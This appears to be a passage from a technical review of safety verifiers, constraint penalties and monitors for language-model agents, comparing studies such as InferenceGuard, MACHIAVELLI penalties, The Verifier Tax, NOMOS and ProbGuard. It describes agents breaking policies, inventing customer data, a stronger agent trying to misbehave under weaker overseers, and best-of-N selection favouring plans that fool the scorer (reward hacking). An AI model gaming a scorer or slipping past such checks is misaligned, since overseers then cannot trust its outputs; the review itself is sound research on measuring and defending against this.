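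All these experiments tested single responses, not agents' plans. Repeating the calibration at the same scale for a travel-planning agent would require 40,000 complete itineraries, each with a task score and a cost.

### Tracking the remaining budget

*Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (Ji, Ramesh et al., 2025) avoids choosing a weight for the cost by tracking the remaining budget. Its system, InferenceGuard, starts each response with a budget d and subtracts the cost of each new piece of text. A traveler does the same when subtracting a $900 flight from $2,000, except that InferenceGuard makes a small adjustment to discount later costs. The system scores the response only on the task while some budget remains, and applies a very large penalty once the budget runs out.

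InferenceGuard searches in blocks of 32 tokens. For each block, it samples 128 possible continuations, scores them and continues from the best quarter. A small neural network called a critic predicts from an unfinished response whether the budget will last and how good the finished response will be. If every continuation fails, the system samples again, excluding at each position the tokens that appeared there in the failed attempts.

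Ji and colleagues prove that the ideal version of this method is safe "almost surely", meaning with probability 1. If the penalty for going over budget is infinite, any strategy with a positive probability of going over has an infinite expected penalty. A strategy with a finite expected penalty therefore has zero probability of going over.

The proof assumes that the model can answer every prompt within the budget and that the system finds the best strategy for doing so. It also assumes that costs are never negative, so a later part of the response can't restore a budget that has already run out. The real system uses a finite penalty, a limited number of samples and a critic that makes mistakes. After its last retry, it continues with the best continuations it has, even if none of them is safe. Most of the average costs that Ji and colleagues report are negative, so the experiments may not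 have met the assumption about costs either.

Ji and colleagues tested two models from before 2025: Alpaca-7B, which has no safety training, and Beaver-7B-v3, which does. The table shows the results for Alpaca. The best-of-N rows each used 500 samples.

| Method | Task score | Average cost | Responses within budget | Seconds per response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 6.15 | 1.33 | 29.5% | 1.1 |
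| Best-of-N, λ = 5 | 6.04 | −1.27 | 52.2% | 145 |
| Best-of-N, λ = 10 | 5.51 | −1.44 | 54.0% | 145 |
| Best-of-N, remaining budget | 7.78 | 0.42 | 65.7% | 145 |
| InferenceGuard with critic | 6.81 | −1.01 | 91.0% | 71 |

A fixed weight gave the lowest average cost in the table but left almost half the responses over budget. InferenceGuard had a slightly higher average cost but far fewer violations. Plans A, B and C also had a good average despite many violations of the cap. Doubling the weight from 5 to 10 raised the share of responses within budget by less than 2 percentage points and lowered the task score by about 9%.

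The clearest comparison is between the two kinds of best-of-N selection, which differ only in how they score candidates. Tracking the budget raised both compliance and the task score. A fixed weight keeps favoring responses that use less of the budget even when every candidate is well within it, so it sacrifices task quality for savings the budget doesn't require.

With Beaver, InferenceGuard kept every response within the budget, up from 75.9% without a search. But about 1 in 11 of Alpaca's responses still exceeded it, so the working system fell short of the theorem's "almost surely" guarantee. The same cost model guided the search and graded the results, so harmful responses that it fails to detect wouldn't show up in the scores. Ji and colleagues tested only two hand-picked weights, and nobody seems to have compared InferenceGuard with a weight calibrated by LARA.

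Plans whose actions have known costs are a simpler case. *Cost-Augmented Monte Carlo Tree Search for LLM-Assisted Planning* (Zhang and Liu, 2025) gives each move in Blocksworld a cost, such as 1 for picking up a block and 3 for stacking it. Its tree search subtracts each move's cost from the remaining budget and stops following a plan when the budget runs out. A plan that reaches the goal scores 100 minus its cost. This gives cost a weight of 1, but the budget cutoff enforces the limit. Any positive weight would rank finished plans in the same order on this part of the score, because they all start from the same 100 points.

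The table gives the percentage of six-step problems that GPT-4.1 solved.

| Budget | GPT-4.1 alone | GPT-4.1 with the search |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly the cost of the cheapest plan | 2 | 71 |
| The cheapest plan plus a margin | 18 | 72 |
| No limit | 40 | 76 |

The tightest budget reduced GPT-4.1's own success rate from 40% to 2%, but reduced the search's by only 5 percentage points. However, even without a budget, the search solved only 4% of long, twelve-step problems, while DeepSeek-R1 alone solved 95%.

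### Penalties for harmful actions in text games

Researchers tried weighted penalties on agents well before language models could plan reliably. Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2021), in *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?*, used 25 text adventure games from the 1980s. They read more than 400,000 lines of the games' source code and rated harmful actions from 1 (minor harms such as trespassing) to 3 (killing a person).

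The agent was CALM. It used GPT-2, an early language model, to suggest actions and learned by trial and error to estimate the value Q of each one. A separate classifier, RoBERTa-large, judged whether an action was immoral. If its score f was above a threshold h, the system lowered the action's value:

Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − λ if f(a) > h, and Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) otherwise,

where s is the situation in the game and a is the action. Hendrycks and colleagues used only one strength, λ = 10, which was large enough to ban flagged actions in effect. The agent still took one when it had no alternative. Unlike a whole-plan verifier, the classifier judged one action at a time, and it was already in place while the agent learned to play.

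In the table, harm is the total severity of an agent's harmful actions toward others in one run, and completion is the percentage of the remaining points that the agent earned. The "perfect classifier" used the researchers' labels.

| Agent | Harm | Completion |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice among suggested actions | 2.75 | 0.88% |
| CALM, no penalty | 3.13 | 3.68% |
| CALM with the classifier | 1.90 | 3.64% |
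| CALM with a perfect classifier | 0.13 | 3.52% |
| Human expert | 14.12 | 100% |

The classifier reduced harm by 39%. Hendrycks and colleagues also give a figure of 64% in their text, but their table doesn't support it. Completion hardly changed, and they concluded that the method works "without sacrificing performance".

The steady average completion doesn't mean much, because the agents completed less than 4% of the games on average. The human experts, who finished them, did more than seven times as much harm as the classifier-guided agent, although their guides contained few unnecessary harmful acts. About 17% of the actions that earned the experts points were immoral. An agent good enough to reach those points would have to choose between earning them and avoiding the penalty, but CALM rarely got that far. Completion also changed substantially in individual games, falling from 4.40%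 to 2.30% in *Sherlock* and rising from 1.79% to 3.57% in *Enchanter*. The experiment shows that a penalty can remove harm that serves no purpose in the game, but it provides little evidence about limits that interfere with the task.

The way the classifier's score entered the formula also mattered. When Hendrycks and colleagues dropped the threshold and subtracted 10 times the classifier's raw score from every action's value, harm rose to 2.42 and completion fell to 3.08%. The classifier was right only 63.4% of the time on a hard test of moral judgment, so small differences in its scores were mostly noise.

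In 2023, Pan and colleagues extended the idea to 134 text games with MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark in which the player chooses from a list of actions. It applies the same formula with separate weights for immoral acts, harm to others' well-being and the pursuit of power. In *Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (2025), Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues retrained the benchmark's agents on ten of the games, with weights of 1, 1 and 2. The agent without a penalty earned 29.7% of the available points and committed 62% more ethical violations than an agent choosing at random. The agent with the penalty earned 27.7% and committed 6% more violations than the random agent.

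That is better evidence than the Jiminy Cricket result. The random agent earned 12.0% of the points, so both trained agents had learned to play, and the penalty removed most of the extra violations while reducing points by 7%. Neither experiment tested a range of weights, so they don't show how the loss of points grows as the penalty increases.

### Agent studies that vary the weight

Mujtaba and colleagues did vary the strength of the constraint, using a different formula. They left the trained agent alone and mixed its choices with those of a classifier:

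π(a) = (1 − α) · P_agent(a) + α · P_classifier(a).

The weight α runs from 0, where the agent alone decides, to 1, where the classifier alone does. Each agent was steered away from one behavior, such as deception or killing. Violations in the table are scaled so that the random agent scores 100. Each of the last two columns covers only the agents steered away from that column's behavior, while points and total violations are averages over all the steered agents.

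| Agent | Points | All violations | Deception | Killing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0 | 29.7% | 162 | 142 | 162 |
| α = 0.2 | 19.2% | 106 | 92 | 104 |
| α = 0.4 | 16.7% | 102 | 84 | 90 |
| α = 0.6 | 14.9% | 99 | 78 | 99 |
| α = 0.8 | 13.0% | 96 | 71 | 74 |
| α = 1 | 11.9% | 95 | 65 | 50 |
| Penalty during training | 27.7% | 106 | 98 | 102 |
| Random | 12.0% | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The first increase in α, from 0 to 0.2, removed over 80% of the violations that the method could remove but also caused nearly 60% of the loss of points. By α = 1, the agent scored no better than random play, though it showed less of the targeted behavior, with half as many killings as the random agent.

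At about the same level of violations, the agent trained with a penalty earned 27.7% of the points, while the mixture with α = 0.2 earned 19.2%. Training under the penalty probably accounts for part of this difference, because that agent could learn other ways to score. The formulas also differ, since a penalty changes the ranking only when the classifier flags something, while in the mixture one choice in five follows the classifier even when the agent's preferred action is harmless.

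False alarms make such interference more harmful. The classifier for killing caught 94% of the relevant actions, but its published scores imply that only about 11% of the actions it flagged involved killing. The killing figures rise between α = 0.4 and α = 0.6, although more weight on the constraint should reduce them. Each agent played only ten runs per game, and rare behaviors are hard to measure with so few.

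In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) let the weight λ change while the agent works. Several overseers, such as smaller language models, score each possible action and a cautious default action, such as doing nothing or asking a person. The penalty Δ for an action is the sum of the absolute differences between each overseer's score for that action and its score for the default. The agent takes the action with the highest U − λΔ, where U is its own estimate of the action's value. Because the differences are absolute, the penalty also applies to actions that the overseers consider safer than the default.

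After each action, the system updates the weight:

λ_new = λ_old + η(ℓ − ρ).

Here ℓ is 1 if the action caused a violation and 0 if it didn't, ρ is the violation rate the user will tolerate, and η is the step size. With ρ = 5% and η = 1, a violation raises λ by 0.95 and a safe action lowers it by 0.05, so 19 safe actions cancel one violation.

Adding up these changes over T actions shows why the rate settles near the target:

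average violation rate = ρ + (λ_final − λ_start) / (ηT).

If λ rises from 0 to 10 over 1,000 actions, the violation rate is 6%. As long as λ stays bounded, the extra term shrinks toward zero as T grows. λ stays bounded if the default action is harmless and a large enough weight always makes the agent choose it. The result holds even if the situations change over time or an adversary chooses them, so this method can handle shifts that would disrupt LARA's calibration.

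Overman and Bayati tested it on the MACHIAVELLI games and on a modified version of SWE-bench, a set of software repair tasks. In the modified SWE-bench, weaker overseers had to restrain a stronger agent that was trying to misbehave. Violation rates closely matched the targets in both settings. On MACHIAVELLI, the method greatly reduced ethical violations while preserving the agents' scores.

*SafeDojo* adjusts the weight in a similar way, but during training. The weight rises when the average safety cost of a batch of robot runs exceeds the budget and falls otherwise.

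Few such studies appear to exist. None reports how often a current language model completes its tasks and how often it stays within its limits at a series of fixed constraint weights, with a verifier that scores whole plans. An engineer building such a system would have to measure both rates at each weight on the system's own tasks, including how many tasks the planner fails to complete because of the penalty.

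Adjusting the weight during use still requires reliable checks. Someone or something has to detect each violation, and the weight rises only after the harm has occurred. With a target violation rate of 5%, an agent that handles 1,000 refunds may pay out about 50 that break the rules. A shop might accept that for small amounts, but it would want a hard cap on large ones.

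## Measuring whether tasks still get done within the limits

To judge a verifier, an engineer has to know how often the agent completes its task without breaking a limit. Separate success and violation rates don't provide this, because they don't show in how many of the completed tasks the agent also broke a limit.

| | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| Completed, no violation | 50 | 0 |
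| Completed, with a violation | 0 | 50 |
| Failed, no violation | 0 | 50 |
| Failed, with a violation | 50 | 0 |
| Success rate | 50% | 50% |
| Violation rate | 50% | 50% |
| Safe success rate | 50% | 0% |

The two agents have the same success rate and the same violation rate, yet the second never completes a booking within the limits. If s is the success rate and v is the share of runs with a violation, the safe success rate can be anywhere from max(0, s − v) to min(s, 1 − v).

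Agents can complete many more tasks than they complete safely. *AgentS4D* (2026) tested 20 combinations of agent software and language model on workplace tasks that expose the agent to risks. The agents completed 93.7% of the tasks, but 70.7% of the completed runs were unsafe, so they completed only about 27.5% of the tasks safely. The combination with the highest completion rate, 98.5%, completed about 10% of the tasks safely.

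A better agent can complete more tasks safely and also more tasks unsafely. In *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026), a test of models that control robots, success on household tasks ranged from 43.1% to 81.9% within one group of models, and nearly half of each model's successes were unsafe. From the least to the most successful model, the share of tasks completed safely rose from about 23% to 44%, and the share completed unsafely rose from about 20% to 38%.

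### The measures to report together

No single number is enough to judge a verifier, because each measure in the table leaves something out.

| Measure | What it counts | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | Tasks completed, with or without a violation | Whether the agent kept the limits |
| Safe success rate | Tasks completed with no violation | Whether the other tasks failed harmlessly |
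| Unsafe success rate | Success rate minus safe success rate | Violations in failed tasks |
| Interception rate | Share of violating proposals that the verifier rejects | Compliant proposals that it also rejects |
| Recovery rate | Share of runs with a rejection that still succeed | How often the agent succeeds without a rejection |
| False rejection rate | Share of compliant proposals that the verifier rejects | Violations that it accepts |
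| Added calls and tokens | Extra model use compared with the same planner alone | What the extra use achieved |

The interception rate is 100% minus the false acceptance rate. It should count proposed violations, whereas the safe success rate should count only violations that took effect. Otherwise, blocking a violation would not improve the safe success rate. *AutoOntologyBench* (2026) makes this distinction by logging requests that the policy rejects without counting them as violations.

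*AutoOntologyBench* also reports the cost per valid success, which is the cost of a run divided by the safe success rate. If a run costs $0.10 without a verifier and 40% of runs succeed safely, each safe success costs $0.25. A verifier that raises the cost of a run to $0.15 and the safe success rate to 75% lowers the cost of each safe success to $0.20.

A low success rate may also result from a flawed test. A strict policy can make a task impossible, so *Permission Denied* (2026), a study of coding agents under security policies, first established which tasks still had a compliant solution and found 82. The usual reference solution worked for 50 of them, and the researchers wrote compliant solutions for the other 32. Some of the original success checks also failed agents that had reached the goal, because they required an incidental detail that the policy blocked, such as installing a tool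 at one exact path.

### "The Verifier Tax"

Sah, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifier Tax*, reported most of these measures together. They ran 2,970 episodes on τ-bench, the simulated airline and retail customer service that Agent-C's developers also used. The planners were two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, and each worked in three systems:

- In the baseline, the model called tools directly, and nothing checked the calls.
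- In Triad, the same model planned the next step, wrote the tool call or reply, and then checked it against general rules, such as identifying the customer first.
- Triad-Safety was the same except that the verifier also received the company's policy.

When the verifier rejected a proposal, it gave a reason and the model tried again. After three rejections in one turn, the system accepted the last proposal anyway. A script then searched the logs for three kinds of violation: changing something before identifying the customer, making an irreversible change without the customer's explicit approval, and inventing data such as a customer ID.

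The table gives the success rate and, after the slash, the safe success rate, both in percent.

| Planner | System | Airline | Retail |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | Baseline | 22.7 / 0.0 | 21.2 / 0.0 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Triad | 25.3 / 0.7 | 20.0 / 0.0 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Triad-Safety | 23.3 / 0.0 | 21.5 / 0.6 |
| GLM-4-9B | Baseline | 28.7 / 0.7 | 4.9 / 2.6 |
| GLM-4-9B | Triad | 26.0 / 5.3 | 5.5 / 4.4 |
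| GLM-4-9B | Triad-Safety | 25.3 / 4.7 | 5.5 / 2.9 |

The verifier intercepted up to 94% of non-compliant proposals, but the safe success rate never rose above 5.3%. Sah and colleagues conclude that verifiers can identify violations but that the agents can't then find a compliant alternative.

The "tax" is the extra computation. Triad and Triad-Safety made 1.6 to 2.2 times as many model calls as the baseline and used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens. Some of this increase came from the separate planning step, so checking alone added less.

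Results for tokens used per safe success are more mixed. For GLM-4-9B on airline tasks, the baseline used about 8.7 million tokens per safe success and Triad about 2.4 million, because Triad had eight safe successes in 150 episodes and the baseline had one. On retail tasks, the figure rose from about 2.0 million to 2.6 million with Triad and 3.7 million with Triad-Safety. These figures are very uncertain because there were so few safe successes.

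### Whether checking lowered safe success

The results don't show that a verifier reduces safe success. Without one, the rate was between 0.0% and 2.6%, so it had almost no room to fall. Safe success rose in six of the eight comparisons with the baseline and stayed at zero in the other two. The study does show that this verifier didn't compensate for the agents' weakness.

The way the script labelled violations may partly explain the low baseline. On the same benchmark, Agent-C's developers found safe success of roughly 17% to 26% for Qwen3-32B without a guard, though they used their own rules. Sah and colleagues also describe, as an example of safe recovery, a run in which GPT-OSS-20B, under Triad-Safety, refuses an improper airline refund, passes the customer to a human and earns full marks. But their results list no safe successes for that planner and system on airline tasks. Either the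 example comes from outside the counted runs, or the script found a violation in a run that the researchers consider safe.

The 94% interception rate is also hard to reconcile with the number of violations. It applies to GPT-OSS-20B on retail tasks, where the paper reports invented data in 93.7% of episodes. Only a third of the episodes ran without a verifier, so at least 90% of the episodes with one must have contained invented data. Yet across both models and both domains, the verifier intervened only about 1.2 times per episode. If those interventions caught 94% of violating proposals, the verifier would have missed only about one violation in every 13 episodes.

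The two figures probably count different things. The verifier had instructions to approve any tool that searches for a customer's record. In Sah and colleagues' main example of invented data, a customer hesitates to share personal details, so the agent searches for "John Doe" with the ZIP code 12345. A verifier following its instructions would approve this search, but the script would flag it. The example comes from the baseline, so the agent wasn't inventing data to get around a verifier. Sah and colleagues recommend a program that rejects any identifier that did not come from an earlier tool result. Unlike their verifier, this program could catch an invented customer ID.

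The recovery figures conflict too. The abstract gives GPT-OSS-20B a recovery rate of 21% on simpler tasks and near 0% on retail tasks. The results table lists two recovery rates for each system, and those for GPT-OSS-20B with Triad-Safety on retail tasks are 0.0% and 17.4%. The discussion gives recovery from 32.0% of 25 safety rejections on airline tasks and from none of three on retail tasks, so the near-zero figure may rest on three cases.

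Rejections also seem less harmful when compared with ordinary runs. Episodes with neither verifier rejections nor tool errors succeeded 21.3% of the time, compared with 18.7% for those with only rejections, 13.1% for those with only tool errors, and 7.7% for those with both. Harder tasks may cause more rejections and errors, so even these differences don't prove that a rejection made an agent fail.

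The same model planned, acted and checked, so the verifier probably shared many of the agent's misunderstandings. A stronger or separately built verifier might do better. The rule that accepted a proposal after three rejections mattered much less. It applied in 28 of the 1,980 episodes with a verifier, and counting those episodes as failures changed the outcome of only one.

Allowing longer conversations didn't solve the problem either. In a separate test on retail tasks, raising the limit from 15 turns to 30 increased GPT-OSS-20B's success rate from 3.2% to 5.2%, and raising it further, up to 80 turns, brought no more improvement. However, the success rate in the main test was about 21% with the same 15-turn limit. Sah and colleagues mention random variation in the simulated customer, but that seems unlikely to explain such a large gap.

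### A rule-based gate on similar tasks

Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with a stronger model. The closest results come from different verifiers. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, Agent-C slightly raised safe success on τ-bench. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) reports larger gains with smaller models on τ²-bench, a later version of the benchmark.

NOMOS turns a written policy into rules and checks each tool call against them. A language model proposes the rules, and a program repairs or discards those that can't work. One proposed rule blocked every tool, including the tools for identifying customers, until the agent had identified the customer. Under that rule, the agent would have broken no policy but would also have completed no tasks. In one test without the program's checks, 8 of 14 airline rules and 3 of 5 retail rules could not have worked.

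Yu and colleagues counted violations with a separate, hand-written set of rules rather than with NOMOS itself. In the table, a "change" is a tool call that can alter the database.

| Planner and tasks | Gate | Success | Safe success | Changes that broke a rule | Changes per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B, airline | No | 39.2% | 32.4% | 66.3% | 1.41 |
| Gemma 4 26B, airline | Yes | 47.6% | 47.6% | 2.6% | 0.46 |
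| Gemma 4 26B, retail | No | 52.4% | 41.0% | 30.8% | 1.34 |
| Gemma 4 26B, retail | Yes | 50.2% | 47.8% | 6.9% | 1.28 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, airline | No | 22.8% | 18.4% | 86.9% | 1.65 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, airline | Yes | 46.8% | 46.8% | 7.1% | 0.11 |

Safe success rose in all three settings, so checking doesn't inevitably lead to low safe success. The gate also made Gemma more consistent on airline tasks, raising the share it completed safely in all five attempts from 16% to 32%.

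With the gate, Llama succeeded in 117 of 250 airline runs but made only 28 changes, so at least 89 of the successes involved no change. This makes the result less impressive than it looks, because the right response to many airline tasks is to refuse, and a gate that blocked everything would presumably score well on those too. Separate success rates for tasks that require a change and tasks that require a refusal would show how much of the gain came from useful work.

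Retail is a better test of useful work because Gemma made almost as many changes with the gate as without it. The result there depends on how one reads the policy, which requires the customer's confirmation before a change. The gate requires a new "yes" for each change. If one "yes" can cover several changes announced together, safe success was 47.1% without the gate, and the gate added only 0.7 points.

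The count of false rejections also depends on how the rules are interpreted. When Yu and colleagues replayed the original airline runs, the gate's rules refused 228 calls. The hand-written rules also refused all 228, but a review of a sample, using Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the original transcripts, found four false rejections. The airline's policy forbids changing basic economy flights but allows cabin upgrades on them. Both sets of rules blocked these upgrades, so comparing them could not reveal the mistake.

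False rejections were far more harmful in other kinds of work. On the security benchmark AgentDojo, the gate reduced success on tasks without an attack by as much as 76 percentage points in one group. It blocked actions on targets the user had not named, which defends well against instructions hidden in a document. But many legitimate tasks require the agent to find the target by reading, such as paying a bill whose account number appears only on the bill.

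Yu and colleagues also compared the gate with a language-model verifier on the airline tasks. Success rates were nearly the same, at 47.6% with the gate and 47.2% with the language model. The average run took 20.1 seconds without a verifier, 21.3 seconds with the gate, and 37.1 seconds with the language model. The language model also needed 347 extra model calls over 250 runs. A "tax" as high as the one Sah and colleagues measured is therefore avoidable when a program can check the rules.

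### Warning the agent before a violation

*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt, Wei and Sun, 2025) describes a monitor that predicts from an agent's current situation whether it is likely to break a limit later, to allow earlier intervention. For example, a household robot that has just left the kitchen with the stove on hasn't yet broken a rule against leaving the stove unattended for more than ten minutes, but the risk is growing.

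ProbGuard first reduces each situation to a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the stove is on and whether the robot is in the kitchen. It then uses records of earlier runs to estimate how often one combination of facts leads to another. From these estimates it calculates the probability that the run will stay safe. If the probability falls below a threshold θ, ProbGuard either stops the agent or adds a warning to its prompt without blocking anything.

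ProbGuard tested this on household tasks with GPT-4o-mini, a 2024 model. It reports the unsafe rate and the completion rate but not the safe success rate. The last column shows the range of safe success rates allowed by the formula at the start of this section, assuming both reported rates cover the same runs.

| Response to a predicted risk | θ | Unsafe | Completed | Possible safe success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
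| No monitor | – | 40.63% | 59.38% | 18.8–59.4% |
| Stop | 0.3 | 29.17% | 48.96% | 19.8–49.0% |
| Stop | 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% | 19.8–41.1% |
| Stop | 0.7 | 5.20% | 20.31% | 15.1–20.3% |
| Stop | 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% | 7.8–10.4% |
| Warn | 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% | 33.7–47.7% |

The warnings reduced unsafe behaviour by 65.37% and preserved 80.4% of the original completion rate. Dantas and colleagues give 80.4% as the completion rate itself, but the actual rate was 47.74%.

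Stopping at the strictest threshold certainly lowered safe success, since the highest possible rate with it is below the lowest possible rate without a monitor. The effect of the warnings is less clear. Without the monitor, the unsafe and completion rates add up to almost exactly 100%, which suggests that the team counted each unmonitored run as either unsafe or completed. If so, safe success fell from 59.4% to 47.7% with the warnings. If some completed runs were also unsafe, it may have risen instead.

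Warning still kept more than four times as many completed tasks as stopping at the same threshold, but it also left more than five times as many unsafe runs. As with a constraint weight, the right threshold depends on how harmful a violation is compared with an unfinished task.

ProbGuard measured false alarms only in a driving simulator, where the monitored system was not a language model. At θ = 0.3, the monitor raised no false alarms and gave up to 15.84 seconds' warning of a violation, though in one scenario it gave only 0.01 seconds. At θ = 0.7, the longest warning was 38.66 seconds, but the monitor also raised an alarm on every safe drive, so its alarms gave no information about whether a violation was coming.

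The monitor's estimates came from 30 earlier runs per household task or driving scenario. The accuracy guarantee requires hundreds of runs or more, so it doesn't cover these experiments.

### How certain the evidence is

In their review of 38 studies, Dantas and colleagues rated the certainty of nine main claims with GRADE, a system from medicine. Each claim started at "high" and lost one level for each of four possible weaknesses: limitations in the studies, conflicting results, test conditions too far from real use, and too little data. Seven of the nine claims ended at "very low" and two at "moderate".

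A "very low" rating means that the reported figure is likely to change substantially with more and larger studies, not that the claim is false. The low ratings largely reflect a lack of replication, since most of the claims rest on one or two studies. These claims include Agent-C's and AgentSpec's perfect compliance, ProbGuard's early warnings and the findings of *The Verifier Tax*. The two claims rated "moderate", neither of which concerns the effect of a verifier, are that no agent scored above 60% on one large safety benchmark and that language models write syntactically correct temporal-logic formulas more than 90% of the time.

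The review attaches even its "very low" rating for *The Verifier Tax* to the wrong claim. Its table lists the paper as evidence that enforcement reduces safe success, although safe success did not fall in any of Sah and colleagues' comparisons. Dantas and colleagues also say that agents invented customer details to get around blocked actions, but the main example comes from the system that blocked nothing.

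The review cites two other benchmarks as partial support. *BeSafe-Bench* (2026) tested 13 agents on 1,312 tasks on the web, on phones and with robots. According to the review, the best agent completed fewer than 40% of its tasks while keeping every safety limit. The benchmark's introduction instead says that fewer than 40% of the agents could complete tasks safely. On either reading, agents often failed to complete tasks safely, but the benchmark didn't test a verifier that blocks actions. *SafeMind* (2025) did include an agent with several stages of checking, and reports that it behaved much more safely while still completing its tasks. This is evidence that checking doesn't have to prevent safe completion.

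One person selected the review's studies, and when the team repeated the search in September 2026, it found only 13 of the original 38. It also found 11 relevant papers that the review had left out, 10 of which had been available during the first search. They include GuardAgent and ShieldAgent, two systems that use a language model to check an agent's actions.

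## Testing whether high-scoring plans really respect the limit

A verifier can judge a random sample of plans accurately and still misjudge the plans that a system uses. In best-of-N selection, a plan may score highest because it is good or because the verifier has overrated it. The more candidates the system compares, the more likely it is to find an overrated one. When this makes the chosen plans worse, researchers call it *over-optimisation* or *reward hacking*.

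### Why selection favours overrated plans

Suppose a trained scorer rates plans from 0 to 10, and a planner proposes three kinds of plan:

- 69% keep the limit and score 7.
- 30% break the limit in an obvious way and score 2.
- 1% break the limit in a way the scorer misses. They score 9, because ignoring the limit lets them do better on the task.

The scorer gives low scores to 30 of every 31 violating plans. The system chooses a compliant plan if at least one of the N candidates complies and none scores 9. The probability of this is 0.99ᴺ − 0.3ᴺ.

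| Candidates N | Average score of the chosen plan | Chance that it complies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.5 | 69% |
| 4 | 7.0 | 95% |
| 10 | 7.2 | 90% |
| 100 | 8.3 | 37% |
| 500 | 9.0 | 0.7% |

A few candidates help the system avoid the obvious violations. After four, each extra candidate mostly adds another chance of drawing a 9. The score keeps rising, so an engineer who watched only the score would see steady progress.

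The ranking makes returned plans more likely to break the limit. If the system instead returned the first plan that scored at least 5, only 1 in 70 returned plans would break the limit, however many attempts the system allowed.

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated what the item is worth. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a simple model of it. If a score is the true quality plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed, the expected true advantage of a plan is its score advantage multiplied by

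Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(noise)).

If true quality and scoring error have equal variances in this model, a plan that scores 4 points above average is on average 2 points better. Selecting more strongly for high scores still helps, but less than the scores suggest. True quality falls only if the scorer is especially wrong about the plans it rates highest. Gao and colleagues give the example of a scorer trained on answers among which the longer ones were better. It may keep rewarding length well after extra length stops helping.

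### Searching against a sound verifier

A system with a sound verifier won't return a plan that breaks the written rule, however many plans it searches. But a longer search can still find plans that pass because of a gap in the rule, such as a cap on listed prices that leaves out some hotel charges. Suppose 1% of passing itineraries have large charges outside the listed price, and their low listed prices leave room for a better hotel, so they rank first. The best of 100 passing itineraries will then be one of them 63% of the time.

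An engineer can test the rule by running the search with far more candidates than the real system will use, then reading the highest-scoring plans. This should reveal gaps in the rule before customers run into them.

Software tests are a less reliable way to check a program, because they cover only some of the inputs it may receive. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, had models write short programs until one passed the standard tests of HumanEval, a coding benchmark. They then ran a larger, hidden set of tests on the programs that passed. One program was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list, but it also turned decimals into whole numbers. It passed the standard tests because they contained only whole numbers.

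More attempts can't raise accuracy above the share of passing programs that are correct. For several weaker models, that share was lower than GPT-4o's accuracy with a single attempt. The error rate among accepted programs also rose with the number of attempts, although the system didn't rank the programs. The models solved the easy tasks early, and wrong programs were more likely to pass on the hard tasks that remained. When Stroebl and colleagues assumed that a wrong program does four times as much harm as a correct one does good, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models in that test, even if running the attempts cost nothing.

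### The curve for best-of-N selection

Gao and colleagues made the best-known measurement of over-optimisation, with GPT-3 models that are now very old. Collecting enough human judgements would have cost too much, so a scorer with 6 billion parameters stood in for people. The researchers trained smaller scorers on its preferences, used them to select chatbot responses, and graded the winners with the large scorer. For best-of-N selection, the true improvement over an ordinary response followed the curve

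R = d(α − βd), where d = √(log N − (N − 1)/N).

The expression under the root is the KL distance between the selected responses and the model's usual ones. α describes how much selection helps at first, and β describes how quickly the scorer's errors reduce the benefit. The improvement peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at d = α/β.

Gao and colleagues chose this formula from results with up to 1,000 candidates, then confirmed it with up to 60,000. As N grows from 1,000 to 60,000, d rises only from 2.4 to 3.2, so with a fairly good scorer the decline may not appear until N is very large. Larger scorers had a smaller β, and scorers trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Using a larger model to write the responses barely changed where the peak occurred, so a better planner doesn't necessarily make a flawed scorer safer to use. Gao and colleagues also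 warned that the formula might not hold for models that can deliberately manipulate the scorer.

A recent follow-up, *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026), measured how the peak depends on the amount of training data. It used a 70-billion-parameter scorer as the standard and trained scorers with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 of its comparisons. With up to 8,192 candidates, the best true improvement grew roughly in proportion to √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. If it were exactly proportional, a 500-fold increase in data, from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, would raise the peak by only about 40%. For the smallest scorer, however, log M fitted almost as well as √(log M), so the exact form is uncertain.

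Aouad and colleagues also prove, in a simplified model, that the useful KL distance grows only with the logarithm of M, the number of labelled comparisons. The actual KL distance grows with the logarithm of N, the number of candidates, so engineers should increase N no faster than M. Many companies will have only a few hundred labelled plans for a limit of their own, which is a reason to keep N small.

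### Remedies that researchers have tested

The recent experiments mostly use small models on mathematics and reasoning problems, where researchers can check the final answer exactly. These experiments measure whether answers are correct, not whether they comply with a limit.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) prove in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* that best-of-N selection with an imperfect scorer can get worse once N passes a threshold. In one test, Phi-3-Mini generated 8,192 answers to each school mathematics problem. Selecting with the weakest of four scorers lowered accuracy by 5.6% compared with taking a single answer, while the two strongest scorers raised it by 12% and 13%.

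Their remedy chooses at random among answers that score above a threshold, with a probability proportional to how far each score exceeds it. An error at the very top of the scale then has less influence than it would if the top answer were always chosen. This turned the weakest scorer's 5.6% loss into a gain of 0.9%, which is within the margin of error of zero, and made little difference with the two strongest scorers. The remedy seems useful mainly as protection against a bad scorer.

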